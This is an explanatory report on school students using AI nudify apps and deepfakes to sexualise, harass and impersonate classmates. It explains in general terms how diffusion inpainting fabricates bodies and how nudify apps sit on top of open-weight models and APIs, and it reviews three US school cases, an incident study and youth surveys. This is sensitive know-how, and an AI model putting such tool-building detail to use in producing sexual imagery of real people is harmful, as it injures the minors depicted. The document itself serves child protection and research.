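# Minors who use AI to harm other minors: sexual deepfakes, harassment and impersonation among classmates

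## What the harm is and how AI tools make it possible

Since 2023, school students in several countries have used AI to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Students have also used it to mock each other and to pose as one another online. In these cases one minor (a person under 18) harms another, often someone in the same classroom. The first widely reported American cases date from mid-2023, when boys at several middle and high schools made fake nudes of girls they knew (Stanford HAI, *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2025). Reported incidents have risen since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the overall number remains unclear.

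Adults also use the same tools against children. Some have a sexual interest in children, and others fabricate a nude of a teenager they have never met and demand money to keep it private. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) treats exploitation by peers as a separate category, with motives that include arousal, curiosity, peer pressure, revenge and bullying. Classmates usually know each other and will keep meeting at school, and the one who made the picture is also a child with a claim to protection.

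### Sexual deepfakes, harassment and impersonation

A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual or nude image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI. The maker is whoever uses the tool to create it, even if they never share it. The person depicted is the one whose face or body the maker used. In the reported school cases, that person is usually a girl.

Most of the research concerns sexual deepfakes, but students can hurt each other with AI in other ways. A fabricated clip can show a classmate taking drugs. Bengio and colleagues list defamation and bullying among the documented uses of such content, and note that the targets of bullying are often children. Impersonation means copying someone's voice, face or way of writing to pass as them. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. But the impersonations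 in their report are mostly frauds against adults, so there is little evidence there of how students use these tools.

Two terms from law and policy cover the sexual images. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a person under 18, and many laws include AI-made images. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is real or fake intimate imagery of a person of any age, made or shared without that person's consent. The categories overlap, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) classifies AI-made NCII as CSAM too when it depicts a child. The paper avoids the phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" suggests that the person agreed.

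There is some disagreement about when the harm begins. Partnership on AI's *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* places it at creation for CSAM and at sharing for other synthetic content. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) counts making a sexual deepfake without consent as sexual abuse, whatever the age of the person depicted. On either view, a student who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate has already done something wrong, even if they show it to nobody.

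### How a model fills in part of a photo

Most current image generators are diffusion models. Developers train them on collections of captioned pictures (one widely used collection holds five billion), and the models learn to turn random noise, like television static, into a picture. To make a new image, the software starts with noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's written description. The result has the shapes, colours and textures typical of the training pictures.

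Editing a photo applies the same process to one part of the frame, a technique called inpainting. The software marks off a region, and the model generates new content for it to fit both the written description and the rest of the photo, which stays unchanged. For example, someone who removes a parked car from a holiday photo gets a stretch of road with matching light and perspective. The camera never recorded the ground under the car, so the model supplies a likely piece of road. If there was an oil stain there, the edited photo will not show it.

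AI tools generate fake nudes in the same way. The original photo doesn't show the body under the clothes, so software cannot recover it, despite advertisements that promise to "remove" clothes. Visible skin and the outline of the clothes may guide the result, and patterns from pictures of other people supply the rest. Because the process starts from random noise, a second attempt on the same photo can produce a different body.

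Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) wanted to test ways of protecting photos against this kind of edit in *BODYBENCH*. They thought it unethical to use real people, so they generated 648 pictures of clothed adults who do not exist. Image-editing software still produced nude bodies for them, which it had to invent because there were no real bodies to reveal.

Inpainting leaves the face and background of the original photo unchanged, so classmates recognise the person at once. Older "face-swap" deepfakes instead put the person's face onto an existing sexual picture or video of another real person. In both kinds, the person whose face is shown is identifiable, and Bengio and colleagues observe that such content can do harm even when viewers know it is synthetic.

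### What stands behind a nudify app

A nudify app is an app or website built or sold to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Its operator rarely has to invent the underlying technology. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), these tools are typically built on general-purpose AI models. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and change them without the developer's checks. The operator adds a page for uploading a photo and a way to pay. Patane's *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 study for the analysis firm Graphika, found services selling bundles of credits under names such as "gems" and "desires".

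Of the 20 nudify sites that Gibson and colleagues examined in 2024, five offered their highest-paying customers an API, a connection that lets one program use another. According to an article from USENIX, a computing association, a customer can use this connection to open their own nudify site that runs on someone else's. Several brands may therefore use the same underlying software.

It is not known how many apps work in each way. The sites advertise AI without naming the model, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced the connection. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides some indirect evidence, based on 24,105 sexual deepfakes collected from an anonymous web forum over 41 days. Detection software attributed about 43% of the images to one family of open-weight models and two thirds of the videos to another. But people on that forum trade models and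 tutorials, so the finding is better evidence about open-weight models than about the apps a 14-year-old is likely to come across.

The difference between a model and an app matters because it determines who can stop misuse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a request or close an account. Once an open-weight model is released, Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out, no central authority can restrict its use. Closing an app also has limited effect, since many apps can use the same model.

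### One incident in five steps

In an invented case, a 14-year-old boy saves a photo of a girl in his class from her social media account. He could as easily have used the school website or his own phone camera. The platform might have limited who can see a minor's pictures, and the school can choose which photos it publishes. Ding and colleagues report that schools in Australia and South Korea have let students take their photos out of the yearbook. The girl herself can do very little, and it is hardly fair to ask her to stay out of class pictures. Qiwei and colleagues tested four methods that add invisible noise to a photo to spoil later edits. Only one gave strong protection, and only when the protector knew in advance exactly which area the other person would edit.

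Next he looks for a tool, and a search result or an advertisement leads him to a nudify app. More companies could intervene here than at any other point: the search engine, the advertising platform, the app store, the payment company and the app itself, which could check his age. Of the 163 nudify sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach from the United Kingdom in April 2026, only two had measures to verify that a user was an adult. Another 61 asked visitors to click "yes" to confirm their age, and the remaining 100 didn't ask. The developer of the underlying model could have intervened earlier, when it chose the training pictures and decided whether to release the model's files.

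He uploads the photo, and a few minutes later there is an image. An app can put a classifier in the way, a program that sorts a request or picture into allowed or blocked, and a company that rents out a model can do the same or cut the app off. The Dutch online-safety organisation Offlimits (2025) found that a few nudify sites displayed a refusal after someone uploaded a photo of a minor. Most of those it tried did not prevent such uploads, and none checked whether the person in the picture had consented. (General-purpose chatbots and image generators have safeguards of their own, of varying strength.)

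The boy posts the picture in a group chat, and one of his friends passes it on. The sharing platform can then act, and so can every student who receives the picture, by reporting it or not forwarding it. A common method, hash matching, finds copies of a known image by comparing short digital fingerprints. It can catch the picture when it is shared again, but not the first time, because nobody has a fingerprint of a new image yet. Since May 2026, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act has required the platforms it covers in the United States to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours.

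When a school learns of a sexual deepfake, it has to deal with the student who made it, the student it depicts, and perhaps a whole class that has seen it. Schools could prepare with lessons for students and a response plan for staff, but Stanford HAI found that most neither talk to students about nudify apps nor train teachers to respond. The finding comes from interviews held between mid-2024 and early 2025, so practices may have changed since.

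If the school or the girl's parents call the police, the case may reach a juvenile court. The court can make an adjudication, a finding that a minor committed an offence, which in many systems is not a criminal conviction. Instead of prosecuting, the authorities can choose diversion, which handles the offence through education, treatment or making amends to the person harmed. Stanford HAI recommends that states put behavioural interventions ahead of punishment when both parties are students.

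Legislators have so far concentrated on the person who makes or shares the image. Ding and colleagues read 63 American state laws on intimate deepfakes and found five that explicitly target technology companies or other technology actors. In the invented case, the law would therefore hold the 14-year-old mostly responsible, and the businesses involved much less so.

### What changed from photo editing and forwarded nudes

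People used pictures to hurt others before AI tools existed. They pasted faces onto naked bodies with ordinary editing software, and teenagers forwarded real nudes that a classmate had sent in confidence. Such forwarding is a common way that "sexting", the exchange of sexual messages or pictures, leads to harm.

| | Editing by hand | Forwarding a real nude | Using a nudify app |
|---|---|---|---|
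| Skill | Practice with editing software | None | None |
| Time | Often hours for a convincing result | Seconds | Minutes |
| Cost | Software and effort | Nothing | Often free at first, then about $1 or less per image |
| What the person needs | A clothed photo and a nude photo of someone else | A real intimate picture | One clothed photo |
| Whose body appears | Someone else's | The person's own | An invented one |

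Gibson and colleagues judge that AI has made sexual deepfakes easier and faster to produce, and more realistic. Their study cannot establish how good the results are, because they declined on ethical grounds to upload anyone's photo and recorded only what sites advertise. There is firmer evidence that making the images now takes less skill. Early face-swap programs required expertise, which kept the number of makers small. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, general-purpose models removed the need for technical skill or extensive footage in 2023, and a single photo became enough. Price matters particularly to teenagers, and nudify sites commonly offer one to five free images, which a student can use without a bank card.

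As making the pictures came to require less skill, the people shown in them also changed. On the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, 55.8% of those depicted were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of that gap comes from the choice of website, because one of the main sites in the earlier research allowed only celebrities. A shift away from celebrities is still plausible, because a program that needs hours of footage is easier to use on film stars, while one that needs a single snapshot works equally well on a girl in the same class.

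For schools, the biggest difference from sexting is that the person depicted may never have shared anything intimate. Adults have long told teenagers not to send nudes, but that advice offers no protection against a tool that can start from a class photo. It is also harder to work out who is responsible, because anyone who could see the victim's profile could have made the fake, whereas often only a few people had a real nude before it spread.

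## Case reports: what documented school incidents show

Most of what the public knows about sexual deepfakes in schools comes from news stories about single incidents. In April 2026, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, and the technology magazine WIRED gathered those stories into a map. At launch, the map covered 88 incidents affecting more than 640 children in 28 countries.

The editors worked from published articles and asked readers to email any cases they had missed. They included only incidents related to schools, which are easier to compare. This excludes university students, local officials and minors whose cases had no link to a school. The number of children is a minimum because many articles don't give one. It is also sensitive to a few large cases, such as one in Iowa that involved about 50 girls.

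Indicator promised to keep updating the map, and more cases have reached the press since April. In September, *Henderson Student Accused Of Creating Nude Images* (Adams, 2026) reported that a middle school student in Kentucky had been charged after police identified two minors in pictures on a device. In November, two mothers in North Carolina said classmates had used a softball photo to make nude images of their daughters, aged 13 and 14 (Focal News, *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters*).

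A close look at individual cases can show how an incident unfolds and where adults could have stepped in, which a count of incidents can't. Three American cases have a public record detailed enough for this.

### Westfield High School, New Jersey, 2023

Singer (2024), in *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools*, used court filings, school emails and interviews to reconstruct what happened at Westfield. According to a lawsuit by one girl and her family, a male student asked to connect with her on Instagram in the summer of 2023, when she was 15 and her account was private. After she accepted, he copied photos of her and several other girls from their accounts, used an AI app to make sexually explicit versions, and shared them with schoolmates in a Snapchat group.

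Tenth-grade girls told administrators about the pictures in October, and the school began to investigate late that month. One of the girls said staff quietly took some boys aside but called the girls by name over the intercom. If so, the whole school could have worked out who was in the pictures.

That week the principal emailed parents about "a situation that resulted in widespread misinformation" and called it a "very serious incident". The school believed that the images no longer existed and that nobody was sharing them. Staff probably could not have been sure of that, because any member of a group chat can keep a copy.

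The district said it consulted the police immediately and gave the year group counselling. One mother said administrators had told her that the boy accused of making the images was suspended for one or two days. The district would not discuss discipline, so the length of the suspension comes from her account. In March 2024, five months after the girls came forward, she told the school board that parents who had filed harassment complaints were still waiting for an official report.

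### Sixth Ward Middle School, Louisiana, 2025

The second case went wrong within one school day. In *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*, Associated Press reporters Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) traced it through a disciplinary hearing and a police report.

At about 7 a.m. on August 26, 2025, a 13-year-old girl and two friends went to their school's guidance counsellor. Boys had been talking about nude pictures of girls at the school, but the three girls had not seen them. The 13-year-old had come to support her friends and did not yet know that there were images of her too. The girls accused a classmate and two students from other schools of making and spreading the pictures.

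No student admitted anything to the staff. The sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing. The students were using Snapchat, where messages disappear seconds after someone views them. The principal came to doubt that the pictures existed. "Kids lie a lot," she later told the hearing. In the afternoon the girl went back to the counsellor and asked to call her father, and she says the school refused.

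The principal checked again at 2 p.m. and still had no pictures. Fifteen minutes later the girl boarded the school bus and saw the boy she suspected showing the images to a friend. A photo taken on the bus supports her account. She slapped him, then hit him again. Two classmates joined in, and she climbed over a seat to punch and stomp on him.

Someone posted a video of the fight on Facebook, and viewers demanded punishment for the students who had hit the boy. In response, officers opened an inquiry into the fight, taking statements and getting search warrants for phones and social media accounts. They found the images only during this inquiry, and the images proved the girls right. They showed eight girls and two adults, according to *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information Related to Sixth Ward Middle School* (2025), a joint statement by the Lafourche Parish Sheriff's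 Office and the school district.

The officials say in their defence that, by the end of the school day, they had no evidence that the images existed and no sign that anyone would turn violent. This defence is fair but incomplete, because the girls had told staff that morning whom they suspected, and the school still let him ride the same bus as the girl.

The district sent her to an alternative school and moved to expel her for 89 school days. At her hearing, about three weeks after the fight, the panel expelled her. That same day, detectives charged the first boy with ten counts of unlawfully spreading AI-made images. The date, September 15, comes from the Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office's *Sheriff Webre Provides Update on Sixth Ward Middle School Investigation* (2025). Detectives brought identical charges against a second boy in December. The sheriff's office did not charge the girl.

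On November 5 the school board let her return on probation, after more than ten weeks away. Her family told KPEL, a local radio station, that the expulsion stays on her record, and her lawyers said they would sue the district in federal court. Her lawyer knew of no school punishment for the boy she had accused. The district said privacy law prevented it from answering, and the superintendent called the public version of events "one-sided". He may be right, since the district can't defend its treatment of the boys while the law keeps their records closed.

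### Cascade High School, Iowa, 2025

The Iowa case involved far more girls and moved much more slowly. Officials at Cascade High School learned of the images on March 25, 2025, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Northeast Iowa school district investigates AI-generated nude images of students* (2025). The people who made the images had taken the girls' photos from social media.

The girls later published a joint statement signed "Voices of the Strong 44", quoted in *The Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American reporting line for child sexual exploitation. By their account, a school official told their parents what had happened and warned them not to talk about it. They said that the next day nobody at school asked how they were or offered counselling, and some of them had to sit next to the boys responsible. In late April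 their parents took an 11-point petition for stronger policies to the school board.

The county sheriff told Iowa Public Radio that such investigations are slow because detectives need subpoenas and search warrants, and then have to comb through a lot of data. The sheriff also said that if the company behind an AI tool is abroad, it can refuse an American subpoena.

Charges followed in September, almost six months after the school found out. WHO Radio's *Three Cascade High School Students Charged Over AI-Generated Nude Images* (2025) reports that the district barred any student charged as a creator or distributor from attending in person. The superintendent would not comment on individual discipline, so it is unclear what happened to the boys before they were charged. A juvenile court has since decided the case, according to KDST's *AI Photo Case Involving Cascade High School Students Adjudicated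 in Juvenile Court*. The families know the outcome, but the county attorney could not discuss the court's findings.

Reports differ on even the basic facts. In April 2025, Hanson reported in *Cascade High students victims of A-I fakes* that 40 students were depicted. The girls said in their own statement that there were 44. In 2026, Fowler cited a Wall Street Journal figure of roughly 50 in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*. KDST reported that each boy faced 196 counts, four for each girl, which implies 49 girls. Those details came from a parent because the county could not release them. Some of the variation probably reflects detectives finding more images over time. Reports also differ on whether the county charged three boys or four.

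The technology is similarly unclear. Fowler mentions an "undressing" website, whereas the early local reports describe girls' heads attached to other nude bodies. These could be two different techniques, or a reporter may have described one loosely. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1350*, the entry for this case in a public catalogue of AI failures, is based on two local news articles and lists neither the tool nor the number of victims. Counting the catalogue's entries would give this case the same weight as one with a single victim.

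### What recurs across the cases

In all three cases the students accused are boys and the students depicted are girls. The students are also young. Singer describes eighth-grade boys in Beverly Hills, California, who made images of girls aged 12 and 13. A Texas student allegedly used photos of teachers as well as classmates, according to FOX 4's *North Texas teen allegedly created AI porn with photos of fellow students*. Press reports may overstate how uniform the gender pattern is, because a boy depicted in such an image might be less willing to come forward.

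The photos were ordinary, and most came from social media. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, two 14-year-olds also took images from yearbooks and FaceTime calls (Fortune, 2026). The Westfield girl had already set her account to private, as adults usually advise. This setting keeps strangers out, but most teenagers accept requests from people at their school.

There is much less information about the tools. Singer mentions widely available nudify apps. In Radnor, Pennsylvania, a boy allegedly paid for an app from Apple's App Store, according to 404 Media, a technology news site. Hollingsworth and Brook do not identify the tool used at Sixth Ward, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether its safeguards failed or it never had any.

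The images spread through group chats and on phones that students showed each other in lunchrooms and on buses. This makes them hard for adults to find, and hash matching cannot stop students from sharing them in person.

For that reason, schools depend on students to tell them. At Westfield and Sixth Ward, the girls depicted reported the images, and in the Texas case a fellow student reported seeing the pictures on the suspect's phone. Schools' responses are less predictable. At Issaquah High School near Seattle, police heard about the images from parents. When a detective asked an assistant principal why the school had not reported them, she asked what she was "supposed to report", according to a police document that Singer obtained. The district's lawyers had advised that schools need not report fake images, but the detective said the law required it. 404 Media found that the school had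 put a staff member depicted in the images in charge of its internal investigation.

Schools usually began asking questions soon after a complaint, but results took much longer. The first charge took about three weeks in Louisiana and nearly six months in Iowa. In Beverly Hills, the school board approved the expulsion of five students two weeks after administrators learned of the images, although the district would not confirm that those students had made them. A school can act on less proof than a prosecutor needs, so a slow criminal case does not justify leaving the students involved in the same classroom.

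### A study of 1,331 incidents

A handful of well-reported cases may not be representative. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from a public database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest came from two other public databases. The incidents go well beyond deepfakes and include, for example, chatbots that encouraged self-harm and a school security system that mistook a bag of chips for a gun.

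Two team members read each incident separately and gave it three codes, then settled their disagreements. The first code was the harm to the individual child, and the second was any wider harm, such as abusive content circulating through a community. The third was the "primary failure mode", meaning whatever went wrong most directly before the harm. This could be a fault in the model, a person's misuse of it, weak governance, or a product in a setting where it didn't belong.

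The largest group of individual harms, with 475 incidents, concerned children's dignity and how others portray them. Sexualisation was by far the most common harm in this group, at 316 incidents. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together made up a third of the whole collection. These incidents involve adults who generated abuse imagery as well as students who targeted classmates. The team did not record who was responsible, so the study gives no total for harm between minors.

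Their main result concerns the failures:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people and organisations deployed or governed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical fault | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but cannot by itself anticipate the harms that people most often report for children. The numbers support this less strongly than they appear to. Coders assigned each incident only one primary failure, so if a student misused an app that had no safeguards, the incident counted as misuse and the totals left out the missing safeguards. The coders also disagreed fairly often. Their agreement on failures was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80. Jiao and colleagues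 call these findings provisional for that reason.

In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a nudify app to make fake nudes of their classmates. Many child-safety measures, such as parental controls on a phone or a chatbot that detects distress, protect a child who is using a product. They could not have helped the girls in these images, who had never used the app. Protection has to come from the tool that makes the image, which could block sexualised images of real people or require proof that the person depicted agreed.

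Jiao and colleagues put this more strongly, writing that controls "conditioned on the user cannot reach this case", which goes too far when the maker is also a minor. An effective age check on a nudify app would protect a girl by stopping a 14-year-old boy in her class from using it, but it would not stop an adult from making the same picture. The paper's recommendation fits this narrower reading: realistic editing of real people's photos should be off by default for minors, backed by proper age checks.

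### What collections of press reports cannot show

Case reports are good evidence that something happened and in what order, but they cannot give a rate. The map shows 88 incidents, and nobody knows how many schools had incidents that no journalist heard about. Indicator cites a UNICEF estimate that as many as 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been victims of sexual deepfakes. That estimate includes deepfakes made by adults as well as by other minors, so it is not a count of school cases, but it is almost two thousand times the number of children on the map.

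Trends are also hard to establish from case reports. In the collection that Jiao and colleagues studied, incidents rose sharply after 2022. Better and cheaper tools are a likely reason, but journalists were also paying more attention, and new laws gave them more to report. The charges in Louisiana were probably the first under a new state law, its author told Hollingsworth (2026, *AP report*). The case then led legislators to propose further bills (WWL Louisiana, *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images*). Coverage can therefore lead to laws, which lead to charges and more coverage, even if students' behaviour stays the same.

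Many cases never become public. Schools keep disciplinary records private, juvenile courts are often closed, and families may not want attention. Some incidents surface only when someone sues. In October 2026 two young women sued a Utah school district, alleging that it did little after boys shared nude pictures of them, some real and some fake. They say the principal urged one of them and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026). If a family followed such advice, their case would not appear in any database. Reported cases are likely to be the larger and more dramatic ones, involving dozens of girls, a fight on video or an arrest.

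One alternative is to ask victims directly. The American advocacy group Encode accepts anonymous reports through its *Child Deepfake Incident Map*. When Encode set up the map, news outlets had documented fewer than twenty American incidents, by the group's count. It took the idea from a South Korean project that recorded more than 500 cases, over five times as many as Indicator's map has for 28 countries. However, outsiders can't easily check anonymous reports, and the same incident may appear more than once.

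The evidence is also limited geographically. The databases behind the 1,331 incidents rely mainly on English-language sources, and Jiao and colleagues did not record where each incident took place. All three cases described at length here are American, partly because American lawsuits, board meetings and police reports give journalists detailed material. If a country has no reported incidents, it may be because few reporters there ask about sexual deepfakes in schools rather than because they are rare.

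## Surveys: how many young people make, see or appear in sexual deepfakes

Surveys can pick up incidents that never reach a journalist, a head teacher or the police. Researchers use answers from a sample of young people to estimate prevalence, the share of a population that has done or experienced something. Published figures for sexual deepfakes range from 1% to 55%, partly because researchers ask about different things.

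A single incident can produce very different survey percentages, all of them correct, depending on the question asked. Suppose a boy in a year group of 100 makes sexual deepfakes of three girls and posts them in a group chat. Five other students forward the pictures, 30 see them, and everyone hears about them. A survey of that year group would find that 1% had made a sexual deepfake, 3% had appeared in one, 6% had shared one, 30% had seen one, and nearly all knew someone involved.

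### The figures side by side

Thorn, an American nonprofit that fights child sexual exploitation, has asked young people about sexual deepfakes in two recent surveys. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) covered ages 13 to 20. For *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), Thorn surveyed children from the age of 9 but asked only those aged 13 or over about deepfakes. *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media, covers all kinds of AI-made sexual content. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, asked teenagers about nudify apps and other image generators.

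The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, instead asks high school students what they have heard about at school. *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) reported CDT's first results on sexual deepfakes, and *Hand in hand* followed in October 2025. The estimate of 1.2 million children comes from UNICEF, the anti-exploitation network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL.

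| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laird and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 1,316 US high school students | Heard of a sexual deepfake of someone linked to their school, shared in the past school year | 15% |
| CDT, quoted by Common Sense Media | Published October 2025 | US high school students | Heard of a shared sexual deepfake of someone linked to their school | 12% |
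| Thorn, first survey | September 27 to October 7, 2024 | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20, including 724 aged 13–17 | "Has anyone ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you?" | 6% (teens: 6%) |
| | | | "Have you ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else?" | 2% (teens: 1%) |
| | | | Knows someone who appeared in one as a minor | 10% (teens: 10%) |
| Thorn, second survey | November 12 to December 1, 2025 | 657 Americans aged 13–17 | Someone made one of them (same wording) | 4% |
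| | | | Made one of someone else (same wording) | 2% |
| | | | Saw one of another child or teenager | 7% (unsure: 13%) |
| Common Sense Media | November 21 to December 9, 2025 | 1,314 Americans aged 13–17 | Made AI "nudes or sexual content" of anyone, real or fictional | 8% |
| | | | Shared such content | 9% |
| | | | Saw sexual content they believed was AI-generated | 44% |
| Steel | January 11 to 24, 2025 | 557 Americans aged 13–17 | Used a nudify app to make an image of themselves | 55% |
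| | | | Someone made an AI nude of them without permission | 36% |
| | | | Someone shared one without permission | 33% |
| UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL | Published February 2026 | Children in 11 countries | Appeared in a sexual deepfake | About 1.2 million children |

Thorn, Common Sense Media and Steel all recruited teenagers through online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, and required a parent's consent. They set quotas so that their samples would resemble the country in age, sex or region, and Thorn and Common Sense Media also weighted the answers. These steps correct for the traits the researchers measured, but not for other differences between families who join survey panels and families who don't.

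### Two surveys from the same weeks

Differences in question wording most likely explain why Common Sense Media's figure is 8% and the figure in Thorn's second survey is 2%. Both figures describe American teenagers aged 13 to 17 who had made something with AI. The research firm Burson carried out both surveys, and the fieldwork overlapped by eleven days.

Thorn asked about deepfake nudes "of someone else", after explaining that these are realistic nude pictures or videos of a real person. Common Sense Media used a much wider category that includes fictional characters and people in revealing clothes. A teenager who generates a picture of a cartoon character in a bikini, or of themselves, could truthfully answer yes to Common Sense Media and no to Thorn. The 8% is therefore best read as a rough ceiling on how many teenagers admit to making sexual deepfakes of other people.

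The 8% cannot be narrowed down using another of Common Sense Media's results, that 63% said the content showed themselves or people they knew. The 63% comes from 231 teenagers who had either made such content or knew someone who had, and only some of them were makers. Multiplying the two percentages, which gives about 5%, would wrongly apply what teenagers reported about their friends to the makers alone.

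Where the two surveys do cover the same ground, the results are close. In Thorn's second survey, 7% had seen a sexual deepfake of another child or teenager. Common Sense Media found that 44% had seen AI-made sexual content, and that 19% of those had seen it of peers, friends or other people they knew. That works out at about 8% of all the teenagers in the survey. By the same method, about 5% had seen AI-made sexual content of themselves, against the 4% in Thorn's survey who said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. (Some of the 5% may have made the picture themselves.)

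This agreement is encouraging, but agreement between two unrelated surveys would be stronger evidence. Burson recruited both samples from opt-in panels, so a flaw in those panels could bias both results in the same direction.

### Knowing someone and hearing about it

In Thorn's first survey, 10% of teenagers knew someone who had appeared in a sexual deepfake as a minor, and 7% knew someone who had made one of another minor. Smaller shares said they had appeared in or made one themselves, as expected, since many teenagers may know the same person.

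Researchers ask teenagers about other people partly because it is easier to admit what a friend did than what you did. But researchers can't use the answers to estimate how many people make or appear in sexual deepfakes unless they also know how many people each teenager would hear such a thing about.

Thorn had asked a looser question in 2023, when 11% of minors aged 9 to 17 said they thought friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. This measures suspicion, but Common Sense Media later described it as minors "personally knowing" someone who had done so, which is a stronger claim.

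In *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024), CDT asked a still broader question, about sexual deepfakes of anyone connected with a student's school. Of the 1,316 students surveyed in grades 9 to 12, 15% had heard of one. Laird and colleagues multiplied this share by the 15.3 million students in American public high schools to get 2.3 million. That figure counts students who had heard of a case, so a single incident at a school of 2,000 could account for 2,000 of them.

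Some of the cases also don't involve minors harming minors. Of the students who had heard of a sexual deepfake, 79% said it showed a student and 74% said a student had shared it. Others didn't know, and some named teachers or other staff.

The 2024 results are often misquoted because the same report contains a much larger number. Forty percent of students knew of a deepfake of any kind linked to their school, while 15% knew of a sexual one. The 40% includes the 18% who had heard of one that did no harm to the person in it and the 18% who had heard of one that was offensive but not sexual. These groups overlap, since a student could have heard of several deepfakes. EdCal's *Survey* (2025), an article for California school administrators, introduces sexual images as a growing problem and gives the 40% figure in the next sentence, so a reader would naturally take it as the share of students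 who knew of sexual deepfakes.

A third number in the CDT report, 39%, covers all non-consensual intimate imagery, so reading it as a figure for deepfakes would overstate how common they are. Most of the imagery was real, since 31% of students had heard of real pictures being passed around.

Thorn's online summary of its second survey could be misread in a similar way. According to the summary, nearly half of teenagers had at least one of several online sexual experiences, including deepfake nudes. Most of that total comes from more common experiences, such as receiving sexual messages or requests for nudes.

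### Where the 55% comes from

Steel writes in the abstract that 55.3% of participants had created at least one image with "nudification tools". According to the results section, 55% had used such a tool on a picture of themselves, and 44% had shared the result, so the figure doesn't show that more than half of American teenagers had made a nude image of a classmate. American law may treat a picture that teenagers make of themselves this way as CSAM, but making one of yourself is very different from making one of a girl who doesn't know about it.

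The 8% and 55% figures come from different questions, but the difference in wording does not explain the size of the gap. If anything, Common Sense Media's question should have produced the higher figure, because it covered pictures that teenagers made of themselves as well as of friends, strangers, celebrities and fictional characters, with any AI tool. If 55% of teenagers had nudified themselves by January 2025, at least as many should have said yes to the wider question that November.

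The answer options probably account for some of it. Steel offered five, from "I have never done this" to doing it on a regular basis, and only the first counts as a no. It is reasonable to count a teenager who had done it once or twice as a yes, but a respondent who clicks at random without reading also has an 80% chance of counting as a user, compared with 50% on a yes/no question.

If the true rate were 8%, roughly 65% of the teenagers would have had to answer at random to produce the survey's 55%. Random answers would give a rate of 80%, so the overall result would be 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.08 × 0.35 ≈ 0.55. It is hard to believe that so many answered at random, because Steel's survey included an attention check, and the panel company, Qualtrics, removed people who rushed or ticked boxes in a pattern.

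Careless answers might explain a good part of the 55%, but Steel's other results show that they can't explain all of it. Only 33% of respondents said they had shared AI-made nudes of adults. If 65% had answered at random throughout, at least 52% would have said yes to that question. So at most 41% of the sample answered at random, which could raise a true rate of 8% to about 38%, but not to 55%.

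The way Steel recruited the sample is another possible cause. Qualtrics showed the consent form to 9,098 parents, and 967 agreed. Of their children, 936 went on to the survey. Steel excluded 264 who gave an age outside the range of 13 to 17, and 115 who didn't finish or failed the checks. That left 557, or about one for every 16 parents approached. More than a quarter of those who began gave an age outside that range, which is odd because Qualtrics had drawn them from a list of children whose parents had put them forward, and it raises the question of who was filling in the form.

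Parents could read all the questions before deciding whether their child could take part. Steel acknowledges that those who refused for religious, cultural or other reasons may have children who use AI differently. Their refusals could have biased the result in either direction, but even strong selection would be unlikely to produce it. If 8% of the 9,098 families had a child who had nudified themselves, those children would have had to be about 14 times as likely as the rest to end up in the final sample, and few parents would have known whether their child had done this.

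A third possibility is that some teenagers misunderstood the definition. The survey described nudification tools as software that "shows what individuals might look like without clothing", and some may have counted a body filter, a joke app or an ordinary nude selfie. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The strongest reason to doubt Steel's figures is that they fit badly with those from Thorn's first survey, which finished three months before Steel's began. Thorn found that 8% of teenagers knew someone who had made a deepfake nude of themselves as a minor. If more than half of teenagers had made one, almost everyone would know someone who had. Thorn also found that 13% had ever sent or posted any sexual picture of themselves, far below the 44% in Steel's sample who had shared a nudified one.

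Steel's figure for victims has the same problem. If 36% of teenagers had appeared in an AI nude made without their permission, an average class of 25 would include nine of them, whereas Thorn's first survey implies one or two.

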